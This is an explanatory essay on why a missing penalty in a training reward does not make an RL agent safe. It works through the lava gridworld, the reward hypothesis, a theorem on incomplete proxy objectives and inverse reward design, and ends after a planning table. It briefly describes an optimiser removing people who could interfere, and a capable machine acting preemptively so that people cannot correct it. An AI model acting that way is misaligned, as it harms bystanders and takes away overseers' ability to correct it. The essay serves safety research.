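# Why a missing penalty in a training reward does not make an AI agent's behaviour safe in deployment

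## The lava example and the ideas it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the *reward*. The agent's designer decides which events raise the reward and which carry a penalty, meaning that they lower it. Nobody can list every hazard in advance, so agents eventually meet hazards after training for which they never received a penalty. AI safety researchers disagree about what the missing penalty means and where the fault lies when the agent comes to harm. A common illustration is a robot that comes across lava.

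### Agents, policies and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the *environment* around it responds with an observation, and the agent updates its internal record and chooses again. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where a robot stands on a map and what lies around it. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward function* gives the agent a number for each step or outcome. The goal is the highest total reward over a whole run, so a good policy will accept small early losses for a larger gain at the end.

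Reward functions often take the form of a weighted sum. The designer picks some *features*, which are measurable properties of a situation or a route (the number of grass cells that the route crosses, for example), and gives each feature a *weight*. A negative weight is a penalty. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write this as

r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

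where ξ is the route, φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values and w is the list of weights. A feature that the designer left out of the sum and a feature with a weight of zero come to the same thing, since neither changes any total.

Engineers do write rewards this way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and asked researchers how they had chosen their reward functions. Researchers described the process for eight publications, and in each case they had started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

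An agent can get a policy from a reward function by planning or by learning. A planner keeps the reward function and a map in memory and uses them to work out the best path when it has to act. A learner tries actions during training, receives rewards, and shifts its policy toward the actions that led to high total reward. After training, a learner typically acts from its policy without consulting the reward function.

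### The robot that meets lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell a story about an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those kinds of ground and writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. This works in the places she has in mind. Once deployed, Rob reaches a kind of ground that Alice never considered, which in the story is lava, for dramatic effect. Her reward function contains no penalty for lava, and Rob drives in.

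Alice did have a preference about lava and would have stated it if asked. The *true reward* is the function that would express what she wants in every situation, including those with lava. The function she wrote is a *proxy reward*. The two lead to the same behaviour on lawns and dirt paths. They lead to different behaviour only in *deployment*, the agent's use after training, because deployment contains lava, which training lacked. Such a difference between the situations in training and deployment is called a *distribution shift*.

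If Alice's reward lists terrains by name and omits lava, lava has a weight of exactly zero. In the original story, Rob's perception system has never had lava in its training data, so its output on lava is meaningless, and so is any reward that depends on that output. In one version of the problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A classifier that has to put every cell into one of those three categories will give lava one of those three rewards. If it classifies lava as the target, the robot heads for the lava as though it were the goal. A missing penalty can therefore be worse than a zero weight, but a zero weight is simpler to work with and is enough to show the disagreement.

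### A small grid

A *gridworld* is a board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a set of gridworlds to test safety properties. In one of them, the edges of a lava lake shift by a cell between training and test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the set with language models as agents. Boards this small don't resemble any real workplace, but Leike and colleagues argue that they limit the number of things that could explain a result, and that an algorithm that misbehaves on a toy board is unlikely to behave safely somewhere more complicated.

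Take a grid with a robot, a target and two routes between them. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell. The detour takes 8 steps and stays on dirt. Every step costs 1, reaching the target pays 10, and the true lava weight is −10. For any route that reaches the target,

score = 10 − (number of steps) + (lava weight) × (number of lava cells).

| Route | Steps | Lava cells | Score with a lava weight of 0 | Score with the true lava weight, −10 |
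|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 10 = −4 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

With a lava weight of zero, the short route scores 4 points more than the route around the lava, but under the true reward it scores 6 points less. The two routes tie at a lava weight of −4. Alice would not have needed the exact figure, because any penalty larger than 4 makes the robot go around the lava.

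These numbers assume that the lava damages the robot but does not stop it, which departs from Alice's story. If the lava destroyed the robot on its second step, the robot would miss the 10 points for the target and finish on −2. An agent that knew this would take the detour for its 2 points, even without a lava penalty. The grid therefore represents harm that does not prevent the robot from completing its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case: a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water if the vase is in its path, which does not stop it from delivering the box.

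### Two ways for a penalty to be absent

Alice may leave lava out of the reward function, so that its weight is 0 instead of −10. Or she may set the weight correctly but train the robot only on maps without lava, so that the −10 never affects its reward. Both cases produce an *absent penalty*, which is a penalty that is part of the true reward but that the robot never received in training.

Nobody could distinguish the two cases by looking at the robot's training rewards. On a map without lava, every route crosses zero lava cells, so the lava term is zero whether the weight is −10 or 0. If two identical robots trained on the same lava-free maps with the same random choices, one under each reward function, they would receive the same reward at every step and finish with the same policy. The lava weight is therefore *unidentified*, meaning that many values are consistent with everything observed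 in training.

Adding lava to the training maps can fix the problem only if the reward function penalises crossing it. A robot that receives −10 at every crossing can learn to take the detour. Without that penalty, the robot receives 6 for the short route through the lava and 2 for the detour, so more training makes it better at driving through lava.

Amodei and colleagues divide accidents in the same way. If the designer has specified the wrong objective, harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If the objective is right, the system can still go wrong because it had too little training data or the data were badly chosen. Leike and colleagues build this distinction into their grids, each of which has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden *performance function* that scores what the designers actually want. They call a problem a specification problem if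 the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are the same. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur together, since an agent may train on an imperfect statement of the goal and then also generalise badly from it.

### Where the gap can sit

People use "the reward" loosely to mean a formula, a neural network that scores behaviour, or the behaviour that training produced, and a penalty can be missing from any of these.

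A hand-written formula is the easiest kind of reward to inspect, because it is a list of terms, and a reader who has thought of lava can see that it is missing. Knox and colleagues reproduce a published reward function for a car crossing an intersection with a blocked view. It gives −0.01 at every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. This is the same structure as the grid's reward, with collisions in place of lava. It has no term for traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle or passenger comfort, all of which Knox and colleagues list among the things a driving reward may need to measure. Tuning by trial and error will catch an omission that causes visibly bad driving during the tests, but it cannot catch one that concerns a hazard the test roads do not contain.

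Designers sometimes overlook a missing penalty because they take for granted what it would protect. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of a robot waiter that earns 1 for every dish it serves. The reward has no penalty for tracking dirt and oil over clean furniture, and designers forget to add one because they are so used to having clean furniture.

For many tasks nobody knows how to write the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method in its title to domains where designing a reward function is hard. Its practitioners replace the formula with a *reward model*, typically a neural network, which learns from people's choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. People look at two outputs, y₁ and y₂, for the same input x and pick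 the one they prefer. The reward model r learns to predict these choices through the formula

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. The finished reward model then supplies the rewards for training the policy.

This formula uses only differences in score. Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of features and people compare routes only on lava-free maps. The lava weight is multiplied by zero for both routes and drops out of the difference, so no number of comparisons can determine it. A neural network has no separate lava weight, but the comparisons still provide no direct evidence about lava, so its score for a lava cell depends on how it extrapolates from dirt and grass.

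The gap can also be in the trained policy, even when the reward function is correct. A planner that has the correct reward, including the −10 penalty, and can recognise lava will compare −4 for crossing with 2 for the detour, and take the detour the first time it meets lava. A learner trained on lava-free maps makes no such comparison. It follows a policy learned by trial and error on those maps, so its behaviour at the edge of the lava depends on how that policy generalises to an input unlike any in training. It may blunder, or it may competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for the second failure.

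### What the zero could mean

The robot is four steps from the target, with lava in the way and a lava weight of zero. Researchers have read that zero in four ways. If the reward function defines the task, the zero means that lava does not matter, and a robot that drives through it for 6 points has solved the problem correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that a reward is evidence only about the situations its designer had in mind, so a zero chosen for an environment without lava is not evidence about lava. Others agree that the reward leaves the question open and look for the answer in other evidence, such as the effort people have already made to keep their surroundings the way they are. Those who study goal misgeneralisation look at the policy. Whether the lava weight is zero or −10, a policy trained where there was no lava may go through lava or around it, depending on what it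 learned.

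## The view that the reward defines the task and a zero means indifference

If we take the reward function literally, Alice's robot did nothing wrong. Her function gave lava a weight of zero, and the short route scored 6 while the detour scored 2, so the robot took the short route. On this view, if she dislikes the result, she should change the function. Hardly anyone would defend the crossing itself, but much work in AI treats the reward as the complete statement of the task, and there is a theory that supports this practice.

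### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence, with all its abilities, serves to maximise reward.

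Sutton's claim is hard to prove or refute until someone defines "goals and purposes". *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the claim is trivially true on one reading. If the goal is a particular policy, the designer can give +1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it takes another. This reward has little practical use, because anyone who could write it would already know the right action in every state, including the states with lava.

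Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took a more demanding reading. They describe a goal as a preference ordering over *histories* (full sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward for each step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the ordering exactly when it meets five conditions:

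- Completeness: for any two prospects, the ordering ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: the rankings never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not change the ranking.
- Continuity: if a prospect ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which depends only on that step.

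The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The last makes it possible to reward each step without considering what came before it.

Completeness is the condition that matters most in the lava example. It allows indifference, such as being equally happy with an apple or a banana, but rules out having no preference at all, which Bowling and colleagues distinguish from indifference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise concludes that a reward can encode only goals under which any two outcomes can be compared. So when Alice writes a reward function with no lava term, she still ranks the lava route against the detour, whether she meant to or not, and she ranks them by number of steps alone.

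The framework also doesn't cover behaviour in situations that never arise. One counterexample to the reward hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) is a goal that prescribes an action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can enforce that goal. Bowling and colleagues accept this because they compare policies only by the histories those policies produce. On a map without lava, a robot that would drive through lava and one that would go around it produce the same histories, so they count as equally good.

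The hypothesis fails for some goals. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no single per-step reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, tasks that call for risk aversion, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. A related case is a goal with a limit. Suppose Alice wanted the robot to get the highest score it could on her original function while averaging no more than half a lava crossing per trip. The best policy would be to choose between the short route and the detour by tossing a fair coin, for an average of 4 points. No lava penalty makes the coin toss the single best policy. The short route scores higher if the penalty is below 4, the detour scores higher if it is above 4, and every mixture of the two scores the same if it is exactly 4. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals of this kind can violate independence and continuity,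 and so are not goals in their sense.

This dispute concerns goals more complicated than Alice's. Her true preference about lava is a weight of −10, which a reward function can easily express. If the reward hypothesis is true, a correct reward function exists, but Alice may not have written it. The literal view therefore needs the further premise that the function she did write is the specification and that everyone should judge the robot by it.

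### A convenient division of labour

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this arrangement the *standard model* of AI, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." Route-finding for satellite navigation works this way, as did the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. Large parts of other fields do too, with control theorists minimising cost functions and economists maximising utility or welfare.

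One attraction of this view is its precision. Two teams with the same reward function can compare their agents by score, and they can add up the rewards to settle whether an agent did its task. Faults are also easier to trace. After the robot drives into lava, an engineer can calculate the reward for each route. If the lava route scores 6 and the detour scores 2, the reward function is wrong. If the lava route scores −4 and the detour scores 2, the function is right, and the engineer should look at the perception, planning or training. A robot that added its own penalties would make this diagnosis harder, because a long detour might then come from caution, confusion or a poor policy.

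The view also fits what engineers do. The driving researchers whom Knox and colleagues surveyed adjusted their rewards until the car drove acceptably, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) observe in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that people constantly revise objectives in practice. On this view, the lava accident reveals a bug in the reward, which Alice fixes by adding a lava term and training again.

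Amodei and colleagues consider leaving side effects to each designer in this way, as part of writing a correct objective for each task. They prefer to look for a more general solution because the same harms recur across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might also work for the other.

Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases. The rules fix the objective completely, and a program that plays to win has nothing else to damage. Russell thinks the standard model is suitable only where people can completely and correctly specify every objective relevant to what the machine can do. He considers this very unlikely once a system leaves the laboratory, and calls the standard model "a mistake" despite its achievements.

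### Indifference and extreme values

Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the others. In their example, the designer of a box-moving robot could add a penalty for knocking over a vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility. Leike and colleagues call the missing requirements "implicit safety constraints", which people usually intend when they set a goal but rarely write down.

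An agent that is indifferent to a large harm may cause it for a tiny gain. Suppose the detour in the grid took 5 steps instead of 8. It would score 5 and the short route would still score 6, so the robot would still drive through the lava, gaining one point under its own reward while doing 10 points of real harm. Indifference would not make the robot seek out lava, however. If the detour took 4 steps, the routes would tie, and the reward function would give the robot no reason to choose the lava.

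So far, the harm depends on how things happen to be laid out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) argued that there is a more systematic danger. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can affect, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The argument is easiest to see when the variables depend on one another, so that pushing some to their limits uses up or displaces the rest.

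A later post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, objects that this is not obvious for modest objectives. Its example is an AI that runs a widget factory. Conventional methods produce 10 widgets, efficient methods 15, and dominating the world's widget industry 10,000. An AI that maximises output has a reason to dominate the industry, but an AI with a target of 15 could apparently just use the efficient methods.

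The post then argues that the danger comes back through uncertainty. Let v be the output and let the AI's score be −(v − 15)², which is highest when v is exactly 15. If random events make the output fluctuate, the expected score is

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Efficient production makes the last term zero, but the variance term remains, so the AI can still raise its score by making output steadier. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or, in the extreme case, remove people who could interfere. The score includes no penalty for any of these measures, so the modest target has the same omission as the ambitious one. How far the AI goes depends on what it can do, so a program that can only reorder stock will not take over an industry.

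### When an incomplete objective must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised the general worry as a theorem. In their model, a state of the world s has L attributes, all of which a human values. True utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

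The human gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the resource limit, and eventually maximizes the proxy. The theorem needs no other assumption about how the robot works.

If the robot's path settles at some state, every uncounted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute, and get a higher proxy score, so the path would not have settled there.

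Ending at the floor may be tolerable if the floor is high, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. For any level of true utility u, however low, a state is acceptable if it is feasible and has true utility of at least u. The theorem requires the set of acceptable states to be *compact* (closed and bounded) for every u. Loosely, this means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, for any incomplete proxy, a low enough floor on even one uncounted attribute guarantees that optimisation drives true utility down to u or below.

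1. If there are no acceptable states, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, because the set is compact, one acceptable state has the highest proxy score of them all.
2. Starting from that state, lower the uncounted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted one. A low enough floor leaves room for this.
3. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score. The highest score open to the robot is therefore above the score of every acceptable state.
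4. The robot eventually pushes the proxy above the best acceptable score. At that point the world cannot be in an acceptable state, so true utility is below u.

The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy and a path along which the robot maximises the proxy while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

Diminishing returns are the main way to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true utility gained per unit of resource used to increase it. If U and C are sums of separate terms, and the resources needed per unit increase in any attribute never approach zero, then the condition holds when each attribute's sensitivity approaches zero as the attribute grows, without ever rising.

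Their own example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Revenue is straightforward to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and expense, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers count only revenue and engagement. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens for every other pair of attributes. On these formulas, the best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, maximising revenue plus engagement brings each of those to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

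### An example with two attributes

A smaller example shows the turning point. Suppose true utility is √a + √b, a + b can be at most 10, and the world starts at a = 2 and b = 2. The proxy counts only a, and the robot uses up the spare resources before it takes anything from b.

| State | a, the proxy score | b | True utility, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Spare resources used up | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
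| One unit moved from b to a | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

For the first six units, the proxy and true utility rise together, and Alice sees no sign of trouble. After that, the robot takes each additional unit of a from b. It never comes near the best state, (5, 5), which has a true utility of 4.47.

The final true utility of 3.16 is still higher than the starting 2.83 because b cannot fall below zero. The theorem's "however low" result needs a much lower floor for b. Suppose that b can fall below zero and that true utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), with the same limit on a + b. True utility then starts at −0.27 and ends at about −1 if the floor for b is 0, −20 if it is −3, and −148 if it is −5.

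### Two repairs

The theorem assumes that the human sets the proxy once and never updates it, and that the robot may change anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what happens when they relax each assumption.

One fix is to hold the uncounted attributes at their starting values. With b fixed at 2, the robot can raise a only to 8, which gives a true utility of 4.24. As long as the proxy values the counted attributes as the human would with everything else held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is hard to do in practice because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this fix with penalties on side effects.

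The other repair lets the human check the world at regular intervals and then change the proxy or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot might wreck an uncounted attribute for a minute gain in a counted one before the first check. The safest choice with such a robot is never to run it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which gives up an uncounted attribute only where doing so increases a counted one. If the human always counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, every small improvement in the proxy also improves true utility.

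In the two-attribute example, an extra unit of b at (8, 2) is worth twice as much as an extra unit of a. If Alice switches the proxy from a to b at that point, the robot moves resources back until she stops it at (5, 5). This works only if she checks often enough to keep up with the robot's changes to the world and the robot does not obstruct the switch. With both repairs, the human can steer the world to the best feasible state by letting the robot trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one in each interval.

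This is close to what a defender of the literal view would recommend, which is to treat the current reward as the full statement of the task, watch the results and revise the reward. But the repair works because Alice can tell at each check which attributes matter most, even if she can't put them all into one function. She can't judge how much a hazard matters if she has never considered it.

### Lava on the shortest path

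The theorem does not cover the lava robot. In the theorem, harm comes from competition for resources. Because a and b draw on the same budget, a robot that pursues a for long enough will take everything it can from b. The lava, by contrast, is on the robot's shortest route. A perfect planner crosses only one lava cell, because crossing a second would gain it nothing. If the lava were one cell to the side, the same planner, with the same zero weight, would never touch it. The vase in the path of the box-moving robot is another case of incidental harm.

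The two kinds of harm differ in how easily someone can correct them. In the two-attribute example, somebody who measures b can watch it fall and step in at (9, 1). The lava robot's true score is as good as possible on every map until the first one with lava on the short route, where it loses 10 points in a single step. Monitoring the earlier trips more carefully would have given no warning.

Incidental harm is easier to fix than competition once someone has thought of it, since any lava penalty above 4 makes the robot go around the lava. In the competition case, Alice could add b to the proxy with a fixed weight, so that the robot maximises a + w·b. The robot would then put all 10 units into a when w is below 1 and all 10 into b when w is above 1, and true utility would end at 3.16 in both cases. To fix this, she would also have to express the diminishing returns in the proxy.

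The theorem is therefore weak evidence about how often missing penalties cause incidental harm, which depends on how many hazards lie in the way of a task. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to become much more likely as environments grow more complex. This is plausible, but they offer it as a reason for research, not as a measurement.

### What the literal view can answer

A defender of the literal view can accept nearly all of this. On that view a zero weight means indifference, so the indifference argument gives designers a reason to write fuller reward functions and test them. The theorem counts against a proxy that nobody revises, and defenders expect designers to revise theirs. They are also right that when Alice has left lava out of her function, she should fix the function rather than train the agent more.

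Their answer is weaker on timing. Revision requires a failure to learn from, or at least a test that happens to include the hazard, and the first crossing may destroy something irreplaceable. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable machine might take preemptive steps to ensure it achieves its stated objective, and people could then lose the chance to correct it. A robot in a gridworld poses no such threat, so the importance of Russell's point depends on the system.

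The view is also little help to Alice if she did set the lava weight to −10 but trained the robot on maps without lava. If the robot then drives through lava, it scores −4, and on this view it has failed at its task. That is correct, but the reward function has no error for Alice to fix.

The literal view is least convincing when it treats a zero as evidence of the designer's preference. Another designer might test the same robot on lava, find that its heatproof wheels take no damage, and deliberately leave lava out of the reward. That designer's function could be identical to Alice's, even though the zero reflects indifference in that case and Alice's was an oversight. A robot given only the function cannot tell which designer wrote it. It would also need to know which environments the designer had in mind, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose to tell it.

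## The view that a reward is evidence only about the situations it was designed for

Suppose Alice's robot has her reward function and a record of the lava-free maps she tested it on. The lava weight made no difference on those maps, so her tests gave her no reason to change it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat a reward function as an observation about what the designer wants and interpret it in light of the environment she designed it for. They call the problem of inferring the true reward from the written one *inverse reward design*.

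In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared this to following instructions well. Someone given a goal has to consider which circumstances the other person had in mind, or they will miss things. The paper makes a similar comparison with ordinary language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. But that conclusion is justified only if the speaker has seen all the apples. If the speaker had looked at only half of them, the listener could conclude nothing about the rest. Alice was in a similar position to that speaker, because she had looked only at lawns and dirt paths.

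### The reward design problem

The formal version starts from the designer's side. A *reward design problem*, a definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take from earlier work by Satinder Singh and others, has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer knows only implicitly;
- a training environment, meaning a map and its rules of movement without any rewards;
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write;
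- a model of the agent, which gives the probability of each route in the training environment under each proxy.

The designer has to pick a proxy that leads the agent to routes with a high true reward. In the inverse problem, the robot starts from the proxy she picked and works out how probable each candidate for the true reward is. It also has the training environment, the list of possible proxies, the agent model and the set of candidates.

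Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect the proxy to the true reward by assuming that the better a proxy makes the robot behave in training, as judged by the true reward, the more likely a designer is to write it. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a company that builds household robots. It fills a warehouse with mock living rooms, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robot tidies them well. The researchers in the survey of self-driving cars worked in much the same way. The assumption allows for mistakes by the designer, and it implies nothing about how the proxy performs outside training.

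Inverse reward design uses the reward function that somebody wrote as its evidence, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning*, a better-known method, infers a reward from how people act.

### From the written reward to the true one

Let v be the weights that Alice wrote and w a candidate for the true weights. If the robot follows v on the training maps, its routes have certain average feature totals, such as 6 dirt cells and 1 grass cell per trip. Call this list φ̄(v). The true value of that behaviour, if w is right, is w·φ̄(v). The assumption about designers then becomes a *likelihood*, the probability that Alice would write v if her true weights were w:

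P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ̄(v)) / Z(w).

The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks one that produces the best behaviour. Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies she could have written add up to 1:

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̄(v′)) dv′,

where v′ runs over those proxies. Bayes' rule turns the likelihood around:

P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) P(w).

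Here P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of a candidate before the robot takes the proxy into account, and P(w | v) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards.

Without Z(w), the robot would wrongly favour whichever candidates give high scores to everything. For example, if reaching the target is worth 1,000 under some candidate, any route to the target has an enormous true value, so the top of the fraction is enormous too. But nearly every proxy that Alice might have written sends the robot to the target, so Z(w) is also enormous, and her choice of v provides little support for the candidate.

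Z(w) also makes the posterior hard to compute. For each v′ in the integral, the robot has to solve a planning problem to find the routes that v′ would produce. Four weights with ten possible values each give 10,000 proxies to plan for, and 50 weights give 10⁵⁰. Statisticians call a likelihood like this *doubly intractable*. Bayes' rule has a second constant, which makes the posterior add up to 1, but computing it requires no further planning, as Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. The two constants are easy to confuse. A NIPS 2017 reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at first thought the integral over proxies was a mistake.

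### Two ways to approximate the posterior

One approximation replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies v₀, v₁, … In the corrected version of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write it as

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ̄(w)) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φ̄(vᵢ)).

The first term covers the case where the designer writes down the candidate w itself. They found that including this term helped, presumably because the true reward is usually a very good proxy for itself and a small sample may contain nothing as good. The routes for the sampled proxies do not depend on w, so the robot can plan them once and reuse them for every candidate, as Mindermann and colleagues do.

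The other approximation replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over routes:

P(v | w) ≈ [ exp(w·φ̄(v)) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ ]^β, up to a constant factor.

The expression in brackets comes from *maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for learning from demonstrations. In that method, a person with true weights w demonstrates route ξ with probability proportional to exp(w·φ(ξ)), so worse routes are less likely but still possible. Raising the expression to the power β has the same effect as observing β independent demonstrations.

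In practice, the robot plans routes on the training maps using Alice's proxy reward and records their average feature totals. It then runs the standard method as though Alice had demonstrated routes with those totals β times, where β is larger if the robot assumes she is more skilled.

After this step, the robot no longer needs the proxy's weights. Two proxies that produce the same behaviour on the training maps yield the same imaginary demonstrations, and so the same posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this unsurprising because their main point is that a proxy only specifies which behaviour is good in the training environment.

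### Why the lava weight drops out

The consequence for lava follows in a few lines. Split the true value of the robot's training behaviour into a lava part and everything else:

w·φ̄(v) = w_lava × (average number of lava cells) + (terms with the other weights).

On maps without lava, the average number of lava cells is zero under Alice's proxy, so w_lava vanishes from the top of the likelihood. It is also zero under every other proxy she could have written, so w_lava vanishes from every term in Z(w). The likelihood therefore depends only on the other weights. If f(w_other) stands for that likelihood, then

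P(w_lava, w_other | v) ∝ f(w_other) × P(w_lava | w_other) × P(w_other).

For any fixed values of the other weights, f(w_other) and P(w_other) are constants, which leaves

P(w_lava | w_other, v) = P(w_lava | w_other).

Given the other weights, the posterior for the lava weight is identical to its prior. The same is true of the approximation by demonstrations, because no route on a lava-free map crosses lava and the lava weight therefore has no effect on the integral.

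The phrase "given the other weights" is needed because Alice's proxy can affect the robot's estimate for lava indirectly if the prior links the weights. For example, a prior might make a lava penalty more probable for designers who also penalise grass. Her proxy is evidence about grass, so under that prior it would also shift the lava estimate. If the prior treats the weights as independent, her proxy has no effect on the lava estimate.

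In *Deep Safety*, a report on the conference where the work appeared, Krakovna (2018) attributes the result to the agent considering lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards equally likely. Strictly, the three rewards explain Alice's proxy equally well, and they are equally likely given the proxy only if they were equally likely in the prior.

The derivation never used the number that Alice wrote for lava, so the result is the same whether the value is 0, +7, −3 or whatever a classifier's error implies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the whole proxy reward at random in their simplest experiment.

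A drawback of this generality is that the formula also discards deliberate penalties. If Alice had written −10 for lava but tested the robot only on lava-free maps, the formula would treat her penalty the same way as an oversight, even though she had very probably thought about lava. The model cannot account for this because it assumes that designers choose weights only for their effect on behaviour in training. That assumption fits a designer who tunes by trial and error much better than one who writes down a list of known hazards.

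### The same function from two designers

Suppose a designer, Ben, tested the robot's heatproof wheels on lava and deliberately gave lava no penalty. Inverse reward design can distinguish his zero penalty from Alice's because their training maps were different.

Suppose Ben's training map is the small grid, with one lava cell on the short route. To simplify the arithmetic, assume he can write only 0 or −10 for lava, the robot plans perfectly and β is 1. The robot takes the short route if he writes 0 and the detour if he writes −10. Assume also that the prior gives equal probability to true lava weights of +10, 0 and −10.

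| True lava weight | True score if Ben writes 0 | True score if Ben writes −10 | Probability that he writes 0 | Posterior after he writes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 16 | 2 | over 99.9% | 50.4% |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 98.2% | 49.5% |
| −10 | −4 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Ben's zero almost rules out that he wants a penalty of 10, since he would then have seen the robot drive into lava and changed the weight. It doesn't show whether he is indifferent to lava or likes it, because he would be content with the short route either way. On Alice's maps, the robot behaves the same whether she writes 0 or −10, so she is equally likely to write either, whatever she wants. Her zero therefore leaves the probability of each of the three possibilities at one in three.

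The example also shows that lava counts as absent, and its weight drops out of the inference, only when no proxy on the designer's list would have led the robot to touch lava during training. If Ben writes −10, the robot takes the detour and never touches lava, yet the posterior probability of a −10 penalty rises to about 98%, because the other proxy would have led the robot into the lava.

All of this requires the robot to have the right training environment. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said this could mean the environment in which the developers tested the system, which they will have on record, or the designer's mental picture of where the robot will go, which nobody has recorded and the robot would have to estimate. He added that people choose test environments partly to communicate what they consider important, and that the model leaves out this potentially large piece of information.

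### Planning with an uncertain lava weight

A posterior is not yet a decision. Put Alice's robot back in the grid, with lava weights of +10, 0 and −10 equally likely.

| Route | Score at +10 | Score at 0 | Score at −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 16 | 6 | −4 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

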